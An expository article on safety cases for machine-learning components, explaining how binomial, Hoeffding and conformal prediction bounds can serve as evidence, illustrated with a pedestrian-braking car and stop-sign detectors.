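# Conformal and Statistical Bounds as Evidence in AI Safety Cases

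## What a safety case must show

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and military aircraft write them, usually for a regulator who decides whether the system may run. The evidence can range from stress calculations to maintenance records. When part of the system has learned its behaviour from data, engineers often want to cite a statistical bound, an upper limit on how often that part goes wrong, calculated from a sample of its performance. How strongly the bound supports the safety claim depends on the rest of the argument.

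A safety case has a main claim at the top. Few main claims can rest directly on a test report, so the author breaks the claim into smaller and smaller sub-claims until every branch ends in an evidence node, which cites a test result, an analysis or a bound. The British Ministry of Defence's definition calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) uses this definition as the starting point for its review of six British industries.

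### A car that brakes for pedestrians

A car with automatic emergency braking might use a neural network, trained on images of people at known distances, to estimate from camera images how far away the nearest pedestrian is. A controller compares the estimate with the distance the car needs to stop, and brakes when the two are equal. An underestimate makes the car brake early, which is a nuisance and can cause a rear-end collision. Overestimates are the main danger because they make the car brake late. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second and the estimate is 2 metres too long, the car will hit the pedestrian at about 20 km/h. Designers can guard against this by subtracting a fixed margin from every estimate, but the car will then brake early more often.

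A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as late braking with a pedestrian ahead. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, so a hazard that leads to collisions at 40 km/h carries more risk than one that leads equally often to collisions at 20 km/h. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to operate. For this car, it might be city streets in daylight, without snow, at up to 50 km/h. Even a strong safety case for that domain does not show that the car can drive safely through snow at night.

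### Two ways to set out the argument

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineers' association, now maintains it. A claim in GSN is a goal. A strategy describes the reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it, and a solution is a reference to an item of evidence. For the braking car, a small part of the argument might run as follows:

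- Goal: the braking system is acceptably safe in its operational design domain.
- Context: the document that defines the domain, and the list of hazards.
- Strategy: argue over each hazard in turn.
- Assumption: the list of hazards is complete.
- Sub-goal: the car brakes too late for a pedestrian no more often than the target allows.
  - Sub-goal: the network seldom overestimates the distance by more than the margin. Solution: a statistical bound from tests on labelled images.
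  - Sub-goal: the brakes slow the car as fast as the controller's calculation supposes. Solution: brake test records.
- Sub-goal: the car seldom brakes without cause. Solution: logs from road trials.

Assumptions in a safety case deserve close scrutiny because the reader has to take them on trust. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An author who lists "the test images resemble real traffic" as an assumption has skipped the hardest part of the work, which is supporting that claim with evidence.

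The other common notation, Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), comes from the safety consultancy Adelard. It uses plainer terms, calling the goals above claims, the strategy an argument and the solutions evidence. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that one can assess as true or false, with examples ranging from "Unit testing is complete" to the safety of a whole system during shutdown. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, finds the two notations similar. Their diagrams differ mainly in the shapes and the direction of the arrows, though CAE users tend to write longer justifications for each step and GSN users rely more on the structure of the diagram.

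Neither notation guarantees that an argument is sound. SCSC's standard states that GSN only documents what an author asserts. Rushby adds that a safety argument is inductive, meaning that its premises strongly support the conclusion without proving it, because no one can test every path through even a medium-sized program or foresee every circumstance the system will meet. Reviewers therefore look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. Rushby recommends this partly to counter confirmation bias, since the people who write a safety case generally want it to succeed.

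### Where safety cases came from

Accidents did much to spread the use of safety cases. Rushby traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which began writing them for its designs after the Windscale accident of 1957 and was legally required to from 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens proposed a wider change across safety law, under which those who create a risk would be responsible for controlling it. The state would set goals and leave the methods to them, with controls in proportion to risk and cost. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and in 1976 another at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin. The European Community responded with a directive that required such plants to produce a safety report.

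The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The regulations followed in 1992. Rushby reports that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry then fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade. It is hard to tell how much of that fall the safety cases caused, and Sujan and colleagues list the shortage of evidence for their effectiveness among the standing criticisms. Another criticism is that they encourage box-ticking, a view Charles Haddon-Cave reached in 2009 after his inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod.

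Early safety cases were long narratives. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design in which computers took part in the emergency shutdown. According to Rushby, the engineers on the British safety case found no good way to fit a computer into the narrative, so they demanded an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. For years afterward, arguments were still buried in prose. Rushby quotes Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, who in 1995 had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the reasoning in them.

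British regulators expect safety cases for high-risk petrochemical sites, and the Ministry of Defence has included them in its procurement of ships, land systems and aircraft since 1996. In the United States, makers of infusion pumps must submit them to the Food and Drug Administration. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) add air-traffic control to the list in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

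Driverless cars are the newest field to adopt safety cases. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent human. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, noted that the January draft prescribed no single performance figure, which leaves each manufacturer to argue for its own. The regulation on vehicle approval can still be stopped if more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

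### A safe system and a good component

Paterson and colleagues hold that a safety claim about a component makes sense only relative to the system around it, its role in that system, the environment and the hazards. For example, a network that misjudges distances can cause harm only when a system uses its estimates.

One example is a camera system that must recognise stop signs. The engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable for the vehicle, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing this by the number of signs a car meets in 1,000 miles gives an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera supplies many frames of each sign, and the decision software combines them, so the engineers must next work out how many frames the detector has to get right. They use the car's speed and worst-case braking to determine how early it must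 do so. The resulting requirement is that the detector find a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections to under 1 per cent of frames and position errors to 1.2 metres.

Each step down that chain relies on facts about the car and the road. An engineer needs the same facts to argue from a good test result back to a safe vehicle. A detector could meet the 95 per cent figure with its misses scattered harmlessly, or with all of them on a few signs that it never detects.

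Rushby notes that, as of 2015, no serious airliner incident had come from software that failed to meet its requirements, but several had come from software that met incorrect requirements. In the braking car, the system claim is that the car seldom hits people. This depends on the component claim that the network seldom overestimates by more than 2 metres, but also on the tyres, the controller's timing and whether the software detected the pedestrian at all.

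### How often it fails, and how well anyone knows

Claims in a safety case may be about probabilities. Rushby (2024) gives the example of a probability of failure on demand below one in 10,000, where a demand is an occasion when the component must act correctly. The braking car faces a demand each time a pedestrian steps into its path.

Nobody can directly observe the failure rate of the component in use. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 demands on average, ten times the limit in Rushby's example. If its developers test it on 1,000 independent demands, it has a 37 per cent chance of passing them all. Suppose instead that they run 30,000 such tests and see no error. A network with an error rate of exactly one in 10,000 would pass them all only about 5 per cent of the time, so the developers can claim a rate below one in 10,000 with 95 per cent statistical confidence.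 This confidence level describes the procedure, which gives a true bound at least 95 per cent of the time if its assumptions hold.

The calculation assumes that the tests were independent and that the test pedestrians were like those the car will meet. An assessor who doubts either assumption may have little confidence in the claim, even though the arithmetic is correct. Assurance confidence is how strongly one is justified in believing the claim after accounting for such doubts. No formula converts 95 per cent statistical confidence into 95 per cent assurance confidence.

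How low the rate has to be is a separate decision that depends on the hazard. An integrity target is the highest dangerous failure rate that a safety function may have. It is set per demand for functions that act occasionally, like emergency braking, and per hour for functions that work continuously, like steering. Worse outcomes require stricter targets. American aviation rules, as Rushby summarises them, require a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be so improbable that no one expects it in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. Many standards sort targets into bands called integrity levels. The choice of target can also be challenged, and SCSC's standard gives the example of a reviewer who asks why a main protection system has one level and its backup a lower one.

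### What machine learning changes

For conventional software, engineers can largely avoid arguing from failure rates. Aircraft developers write system requirements, then refine them into software requirements and then code. Reviewers check each stage against the one before. The industry's guideline, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Rushby describes the aim as correctness, meaning that the code does what the requirements specify and nothing else.

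A learned component breaks this chain near the top, because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian at 20 metres looks like. Paterson and colleagues describe how data sets replace the detailed specification. Developers supply labelled images, and training searches for a function that approximates an unknown one. A reviewer reading the trained model line by line would find only arithmetic on millions of learned numbers, with no requirement to check them against. Exhaustive testing is also infeasible, since a single high-definition frame contains over 6 million values.

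Some errors also remain after even the best training, and the requirements have to allow for them. The York stop-sign detector may miss one frame in twenty and still comply. The older standard for cars, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A network that misjudges the distance to someone in a dark coat has not malfunctioned in that sense, because every part is working as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards, which come from the limits of the intended function.

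In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what a full argument for such a component involves. They built SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator, and published the whole safety case for its learned part. They followed AMLAS, the method Paterson and colleagues describe, which calls for 34 separate items of evidence and documentation. The safety case was large even though they kept the operational design domain as small as they could. They also found that simulated training images are a particularly weak source of negative examples, which are scenes without a pedestrian. Weaknesses like this in the data carry over to any error rate measured from it.

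Developers have no specification to check the network against and cannot expect zero errors, so they have to show statistically that dangerous errors are rare enough. One way is to count failures in testing. Another is conformal prediction, which uses the network's errors on labelled images held out from training to calculate a margin that will be wide enough with a chosen probability. For the braking car, a margin of 2 metres might cover the overestimate 99 times in 100.

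## What a conformal or statistical bound guarantees

The braking car's engineers may write that the margin fails at most once in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, whether they count failures or use conformal prediction. The claim means something different in each case, because the two methods assign probability to different things.

The target α is the highest acceptable failure rate, which is 0.001 for the braking car. The error level δ is the chance that a method yields a false bound even when its assumptions hold. A δ of 0.05 means 95 per cent statistical confidence.

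### Counting failures

Suppose the engineers fix the margin and then record n encounters. A failure is an encounter in which the network overestimates the distance by more than the margin. If the encounters are independent and each has the same unknown failure probability p, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The exact binomial bound is the largest p for which the probability of getting the observed number of failures or fewer is at least δ.

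The chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to δ gives an upper bound on the failure rate p of 1 − δ^(1/n), or roughly 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. This is how 30,000 clean tests supported a rate below one in 10,000. For a rate of one in 1,000, the engineers need 2,995 encounters without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 4,740 in total. They also have to fix the number of encounters in advance, because the confidence level no longer holds if they keep testing until the result looks good. E-processes, which are running measures of evidence, lift this restriction.

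Hoeffding's inequality (1963) applies to any loss between 0 and 1, including a simple success or failure scored as 0 or 1. A loss is a number that grows with the harm done. The chance that the average loss in n independent trials falls below the true average by x or more is at most e^(−2nx²). So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average is at most the observed average plus √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

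This generality requires many more trials. To estimate a failure rate to within 0.001 in either direction with 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.84 million trials. Even a one-sided upper bound of 0.001 after no failures takes about 1.5 million. Most of the difference from 2,995 arises because this form of the inequality ignores how rare failures are. It has to hold even for a component that fails half the time, whose observed failure rate fluctuates far more.

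*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) presents this version of Hoeffding's bound for illustration only. Hoeffding also proved a tighter bound that does depend on the failure rate. With no failures, it reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, which brings the required sample size back to 2,995. For success-or-failure outcomes, the paper recommends always using the exact binomial bound. It also proves that no method can give a useful upper bound on the average of an unbounded loss without further assumptions about the loss's distribution, so an engineer who wants to bound average harm without those assumptions has to cap the harm first.

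### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets the data set the margin. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it from the late 1990s onwards. The split version, which needs only one round of training, is the most common in practice. For the braking car it works as follows:

1. Train the network on one set of images, then leave it unchanged.
2. Choose a score that is larger the worse the prediction. Here it is the predicted distance minus the true distance, so only overestimates score above zero.
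3. Compute the score for each of n calibration encounters that played no part in training.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. That score is the margin.
5. In each new encounter, predict that the pedestrian is at least as far away as the network's estimate minus the margin.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) states the theorem that the prediction in step 5 is true with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration encounters and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A safety case needs evidence that real traffic meets this condition. If no two scores are equal, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the method is only slightly more conservative than required.

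With 4,999 independent calibration encounters and a target miscoverage rate of 0.001, the margin is the score at position 0.999 × 5,000 = 4,995 in ascending order, which is the fifth largest. If the five largest overestimates are 4.3, 3.4, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6 metres, the margin is 2.6 metres.

The proof only requires counting ranks. When the new encounter's score is added to the 4,999 others, it is equally likely to take any of the 5,000 ranks, because the order carries no information. It exceeds the 5th largest calibration score only if it is among the top five of all 5,000, which has a chance of 5 in 5,000. Sun (2022) gives the same argument in general form in *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*. The argument does not depend on how good the network is or how its errors are distributed.

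With fewer than 999 calibration encounters, the position in step 4 lies beyond the end of the list and the margin is infinite. The engineers must also choose the network and the score before they look at the calibration scores. If they calibrate two networks and keep the one with the smaller errors on the same calibration set, the theorem no longer applies.

### The calibration set in hand

The 0.001 in this theorem is an average over both the new encounter and the draw of the calibration set, as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. This is called marginal coverage. A manufacturer, however, has only one calibration set and ships one margin. If that set happened to contain unusually few bad overestimates, the margin will remain too small in every car.

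For independent encounters from a single distribution, the size of this problem is known exactly. If each score is replaced by the fraction of all possible encounters that score lower, the new scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, provided the original scores have a continuous distribution. The coverage of the margin is then the 4,995th smallest of 4,999 evenly distributed random numbers. Such a number follows a Beta distribution, so the miscoverage, given the calibration set, follows Beta(5, 4995).

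The mean of that distribution is 0.001, which is the marginal guarantee. Its 95th percentile is about 0.0018, so one calibration set in twenty gives a margin that fails at least 1.8 times as often as the target. The true failure rate exceeds 0.001 for about 44 per cent of calibration sets. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the realised coverage, and that the lower tail of the Beta distribution gives the frequency of bad calibration sets.

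A calibration-conditional bound controls that tail. The engineers ask for a margin whose miscoverage is at most 0.001 for 95 per cent of calibration sets. Using the r-th largest score as the margin gives a miscoverage that follows Beta(r, 5000 − r), so they can try each rank in turn:

| Score used as margin | Margin in the example | Average miscoverage | Chance that miscoverage exceeds 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
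| 5th largest | 2.6 m | 0.0010 | 44% |
| 3rd largest | 3.0 m | 0.0006 | 12% |
| 2nd largest | 3.4 m | 0.0004 | 4% |
| Largest | 4.3 m | 0.0002 | 0.7% |

Only the two largest scores meet the 95 per cent requirement, so the smallest allowable margin is 3.4 metres. This is 0.8 metres more than in the marginal version, so the car brakes earlier in every encounter. With less data, the engineers would have to use the largest score, which meets the requirement only if there are at least 2,995 encounters. The zero-failure test requires the same number because it uses the same condition, 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

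Vovk (2012) showed in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that the split method has this kind of validity automatically. Full conformal prediction, which retrains the network for each candidate answer, has no such general guarantee. The result also requires a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that encounters are drawn independently from one distribution, because otherwise the observed frequencies of the calibration scores may not approach the true ones. Engineers can use the Beta distribution to calculate how large the calibration set must be, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does when estimating which states a control system can reach.

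A check on fresh data will not quickly show whether the assumptions hold. Suppose the engineers test the 2.6-metre margin on another 5,000 encounters and expect five failures. The number of failures varies both because the test is finite and because the margin came from a random calibration set. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that this number follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. In this case, ten or more failures would occur about 9 per cent of the time even if every assumption held.

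### From misses to harm

When the network overestimates a pedestrian's distance, coverage counts an error of 3 metres and an error of 10 metres as the same failure. Since risk depends on severity as well as frequency, engineers may prefer to bound an average loss. The two standard ways to do so differ in the same way as marginal and calibration-conditional coverage.

Conformal risk control is the marginal kind. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, take a setting λ, such as the margin, and a loss that has a ceiling B and never increases as λ grows. They choose the smallest λ for which

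(sum of the n calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss in a new encounter is then at most α, for a reason similar to the rank argument. If the engineers knew the new encounter's loss, they could choose λ so that the average loss over all n + 1 encounters was at most α, and by exchangeability the new encounter's expected loss would also be at most α. Because they don't know that loss, they use the ceiling in its place, which makes their choice of λ at least as cautious.

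Suppose the loss is the speed at which the car hits the pedestrian, capped at 50 km/h, and the target is an average of 0.02 km/h per encounter. Across 5,000 encounters that allows a total of 100 km/h, and the cap accounts for 50 of that, leaving 50. With a margin of 2.6 metres, four calibration encounters exceed the margin, by 1.7, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 metres. At a braking rate of 8 m/s², the impact speeds are about 19, 13, 9 and 6 km/h, which add up to 47, so the margin passes. But an average of 0.02 km/h could mean one collision at 20 km/h in every 1,000 encounters or one at 50 km/h in every 2,500, and an assessor may judge those very differently.

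The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. In the paper's experiments, the researchers calibrated a system that marks polyps in images of the gut so that it would miss at most 10 per cent of the polyp area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10 per cent.

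Risk-controlling prediction sets give a calibration-conditional guarantee. Bates and colleagues define them by a pair (α, δ), requiring that the true average loss be at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set. The procedure starts from a very wide margin and narrows it for as long as an upper confidence bound on the loss stays below α. Searching through many margins preserves the confidence level, provided that the loss never increases as the margin widens. The search can then choose a margin whose true loss exceeds α only by passing the point where the true loss equals α. This requires the confidence bound at that one point to be false, which happens with probability at most δ.

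For success-or-failure losses, the upper bound can be the exact binomial bound, which gives the same result as before. With 4,999 encounters, one overestimate beyond the margin gives an upper bound of about 0.00095, and two give about 0.0013. The engineers therefore cannot lower the margin below 3.4 metres, the second-largest score.

### When more caution can do more harm

Because a wider margin also makes the car brake early more often, the total harm falls at first and then rises as the margin grows. Conformal risk control can fail badly for such losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct one whose true average comes arbitrarily close to the ceiling, whatever the target. A safe repair is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this helps little if caution itself becomes very harmful.

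*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by testing each setting in a list drawn up in advance. For each setting, engineers use independent calibration cases to test the hypothesis that its true risk is above α. They compute a p-value, which is small when the data would be surprising under that hypothesis, and approve the setting if the p-value is small enough to reject the hypothesis. They correct for the number of tests so that the chance of wrongly approving even one setting is at most δ. They may then pick any approved setting, including the one that performs best on the same data.

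The correction increases the amount of data needed. With 50 candidate settings, the simple Bonferroni method tests each at 0.05/50, or 0.001, so a setting with no failures needs 6,905 encounters to pass instead of 2,995. An approach that needs less data is to order the settings before seeing the data, for instance from the widest margin to the narrowest, test each at the full 0.05 and stop at the first that fails. The method can also limit late braking and needless braking at once. It may approve nothing, which means the available data don't show that any candidate is safe enough.

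Researchers extended conformal risk control to non-monotone losses in 2026. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the original proof into two parts. A loss that never increases makes the choice of setting stable, and that stability yields the guarantee, so other stable methods can have one too. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives finite-sample guarantees for a list of settings if the calibration set is large compared with the list. For losses that do fall with caution, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid method while still assuming only exchangeability.

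### Averages can hide a group

Even the calibration-conditional bound is an average over encounters. Suppose wheelchair users make up 2 per cent of the pedestrians the car meets, and the margin fails for 5 per cent of them and never for anyone else. The overall miscoverage is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so the stated bound of 0.001 holds even though the failure rate for wheelchair users is fifty times higher.

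Group-wise calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, works with groups that the engineers can name beforehand. They sort the calibration encounters into these groups, compute a separate margin for each, and use the margin for the new pedestrian's group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage of at least 1 − α then holds within every group. However, each group must meet the sample requirement separately. Of 4,999 encounters, only about 100 would involve wheelchair users, far short of the 999 needed for a finite margin. Reaching 999 at their natural frequency would take some 50,000 encounters, so in practice the engineers would deliberately collect more encounters with wheelchair users. The car must also identify the pedestrian's group correctly, or it will use the wrong margin.

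Groups can arise from the car's own decisions. According to the textbook, coverage may fall well below its nominal level among cases selected because of their predictions. The braking controller constantly selects cases this way. The encounters in which it does not brake because the pedestrian seems far away include disproportionately many overestimates of distance.

Shrinking the groups cannot give every input its own useful guarantee without further assumptions if inputs vary continuously, as camera images practically do. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that any method with coverage of 1 − α at every input, whatever the distribution, must return an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1 − α. The exact image in front of the car is almost certainly not in the calibration set, so the calibration data would look the same even if the network were wildly wrong on that image alone.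 Scores that adapt to the input can still help. Dividing each error by an estimate of its likely size gives hard images a wider margin, which often evens out the coverage in practice, but the guarantee still holds only on average, not for each image.

### Coverage without information

An infinitely wide margin is also valid, as Sun notes. A car that always allowed for a pedestrian directly in front of the bumper would never brake late, but it could not drive at all. The textbook gives an even less informative example, a procedure that ignores its input, answers "any distance at all" 99.9 per cent of the time and gives no answer otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 0.999 for every image.

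So an assessor can learn little from a coverage figure about how good the network is. A poor network gets valid coverage too, but with a margin so wide that the car is useless in traffic. A better network gives a narrower margin, so a safety case that cites coverage should also state the width of the margin.

For each bound, the table lists what its probability is taken over, what must be settled beforehand, and what an engineer may claim if the assumptions hold.

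| Bound | What is random | What is fixed | Sentence it licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | The test encounters | The network, the margin and the number of tests | "With 95% confidence, this margin fails in at most 1 encounter in 1,000." |
| Hoeffding (two-sided) | The test encounters | The network, the margin, the number of tests and a loss between 0 and 1 | "With 95% confidence, the true average loss is within 0.001 of the average we observed." |
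| Split conformal | The calibration set and the new encounter | The network, the score and α | "Averaged over calibration sets, margins computed this way fail in at most 1 new encounter in 1,000." |
| Calibration-conditional | The calibration set | The network, the score, α and δ | "With 95% confidence, the margin from our calibration set fails in at most 1 future encounter in 1,000." |
| Group-wise conformal | The calibration set and a new encounter from the group | The network, the score, the groups and α | "Within each named group, margins computed this way fail on average in at most 1 new encounter in 1,000." |
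| Conformal risk control | The calibration set and the new encounter | The network, α and a capped loss that never rises with caution | "Averaged over calibration sets, the expected impact speed is at most 0.02 km/h per encounter." |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | The calibration set | The network, α, δ and a loss that never rises with caution | "With 95% confidence, the average loss under our chosen margin is at most the target." |
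| Learn Then Test | The calibration set | The network, the list of settings, the losses, α and δ | "With 95% confidence, every setting we approved keeps its average loss at or below the target." |

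## How a bound enters a safety argument

The braking car's engineers calculated from 4,999 recorded errors that, with 95 per cent confidence, a margin of 3.4 metres fails in at most one future encounter in 1,000. But the safety requirement concerns how often the car's controller receives a dangerously long distance estimate on real streets. The engineers need six premises to get from the calculation to the requirement and then to the hazard, and each premise extends what they can claim.

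| Premise | What the engineers may then say | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The computation is correct | The formula gives a 3.4-metre margin for these 4,999 recorded errors. | Independent recalculation; a dated record of the network and score |
| The data meet the theorem's sampling conditions | With 95% confidence, the recorded error would exceed 3.4 metres in at most 1 encounter in 1,000 in the operational design domain. | Collection logs, compared with traffic data |
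| The labels are right | The same holds for the real error. | Repeat measurements of distance |
| The model in service is the model tested | The same holds for the network in the car. | Tests rerun on the car's own computer |
| The measured event is the safety-relevant one | The controller receives a dangerously long distance in at most 1 encounter in 1,000, so the network meets its requirement. | A trace from the braking decision back to the score |
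| The requirement suffices for the hazard | The network adds acceptably little to the risk of late braking. | Hazard analysis; simulation |

The computation is the easiest premise to check, but a programmer who miscounts by one and takes the third-largest score sets the margin at 3.0 metres and raises the chance of a false bound from 4 to 12 per cent. The sampling premise is much harder to support, because it involves comparing the calibration encounters with traffic that has not happened yet.

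Wrong labels can use up the whole allowed failure rate. If the recorded distance to a pedestrian is longer than the real one, an overestimate by the network looks smaller than it was. Suppose one label in 2,000 could hide a failure in this way. The recorded failure rate must then stay below 0.0005 for the real one to stay below 0.001, and a test without failures needs 5,990 encounters instead of 2,995. With 4,999 encounters, even the largest score would not give a 95 per cent bound as low as 0.0005.

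The network in the car may also differ from the one on the test bench. Paterson and colleagues describe a detector that developers build with one software library and install with a lighter one, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. They would rerun the verification tests on the deployment hardware. If the lighter distance estimator added 0.3 metres to every estimate, two calibration errors instead of one would exceed the 3.4-metre margin. The upper bound would rise from 0.00095 to about 0.0013, which is above the target.

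The fifth premise fails if the engineers score the wrong thing. The controller uses the distance estimate available when it must decide whether to brake, so an error measured a second earlier may be irrelevant. If the software never detects a pedestrian, it produces no distance estimate. Unless the engineers count that encounter as a failure, the data will omit the most dangerous cases.

The last premise links the component to the hazard, which depends on the rest of the car. Paterson and colleagues suggest checking this premise by expert review, or by simulating a system whose component meets its requirements to see how the system behaves in a range of situations.

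### Arguing for the premises, or putting numbers on them

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, would not let an author list all six premises as assumptions. They want separate claims, each with its own evidence, that the test data were unseen during development, are representative of the intended use and are correctly labelled.

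AMLAS, the York method, does much the same for the whole life of a component. Its verification pattern uses the test results to support the claim that the requirement is satisfied. Other claims in the pattern state that the test data are sufficient, the test platform resembles the operational one, and verification was independent of development. Separate patterns cover labels, requirements and deployment. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) presents an earlier version, which marks six points that need a separate argument for confidence, including the test data and the verification evidence.

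AMLAS does not specify which statistic belongs in the evidence node. The worked example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes, but sets no confidence level for it. An engineer could cite a conformal bound instead, but that requires a random sample of operation. Paterson and colleagues want testers to collect verification data with an "adversarial mindset", so that difficult cases appear more often than they do on the road. Such data is good for finding faults but can bias the measured failure rate. The rate might well be too high, which would be safe, but it could also be too low if testers load the set with fog and leave out a common condition that the network handles badly. The simplest remedy is to keep two sets, a random one for the bound and a difficult one for finding faults.

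Kläs and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer institute for software engineering, go further and quantify some of the premises. Their safety case has two branches, each based on a different criterion for acceptable risk. In the first, they argue that developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In the second, they argue that the failure rate meets a fixed target, which might come from a comparison with human drivers. Each branch covers a weakness in the other, since a product may still be unsafe after developers have done everything practicable, and a lenient target could let them stop while practicable improvements remain. Evidence from training supports only the first branch, because it shows that developers removed faults but not how often the remaining faults cause failures.

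Their example of the second branch is a network that recognises stop signs. A safety-related failure occurs when it reports no sign where there is one. The target is a probability below 0.002 that such a failure occurs without a warning to the rest of the car, with 99.99 per cent confidence. On 100,000 images of stop signs, an exact binomial bound allows fewer than 149 misses. The calculation then takes in other facts about the system, and the upper bound that the test must achieve changes with each:

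| What the argument takes into account | Required test bound, perfect labels | Required test bound, 1 label in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Also: 1 input in 2,000 comes from outside the domain | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Also: a monitor catches at least 30% of failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Also: a GPS check detects most use outside Germany | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The deductions are deliberately conservative. The argument counts the network as failing on every input from outside its domain, and counts every wrong label as a hidden failure. Wrong labels alone reduce the permitted misses from 149 to 64. The credits are also conservative. In the example, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures, or 42 per cent, but the argument uses only the lower confidence limit of 30 per cent.

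The published formula is still slightly too optimistic. It counts catches by the monitor on all inputs, although the 30 per cent applies only to inputs inside the domain. The error here is about three in ten million, which is too small to matter. The test bound and the monitor bound can also each be false one time in 10,000, so the combined result supports at most 99.98 per cent confidence.

A larger weakness is that some inputs to the formula are not measurements. The share of use outside the domain comes partly from expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues also advise against counting the benefit of advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs in the calculation, since nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the domain, but they still recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence. They work through only one kind of data fault, wrong labels, and leave biased collection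 and correlated images to later work. The approach is still the most useful of those described here for an assessor, who can see how much each doubt changes the result and dispute the figure.

### Conformal prediction as a monitor

Conformal bounds can also enter the argument through a monitor that runs alongside the network. *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) presents one for classifiers. For each input, conformal prediction produces a set of plausible labels, and these sets omit the true label no more often than a chosen rate. If the set contains one label, the system accepts that label, but if it contains several, the monitor raises an alarm so that a person or another part of the system can take over. An empty set may mean that the input is unlike anything in the data.

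The monitor was tested on German traffic signs and on sensor readings from a small robot. With the error rate set at 1 per cent, one version made errors on 1.1 per cent of the traffic sign test images and raised an alarm on 3.5 per cent. The robot's network was less accurate, and the same version kept errors to 0.9 per cent only by raising an alarm on 63 per cent of the inputs.

The guarantee bounds the error rate across all inputs, but the system acts only on those it accepts. Boursinos and Koutsoukos treat a single-label prediction as having the chosen error rate, although the guarantee does not imply this. Another version of the robot's monitor raised an alarm on 93.9 per cent of inputs and made errors on 0.9 per cent. If all those errors were among the 6.1 per cent of inputs that raised no alarm, nearly 15 per cent of the answers for those inputs were wrong. A safety case would therefore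 need a separate bound for accepted inputs and evidence that the system responds safely to alarms.

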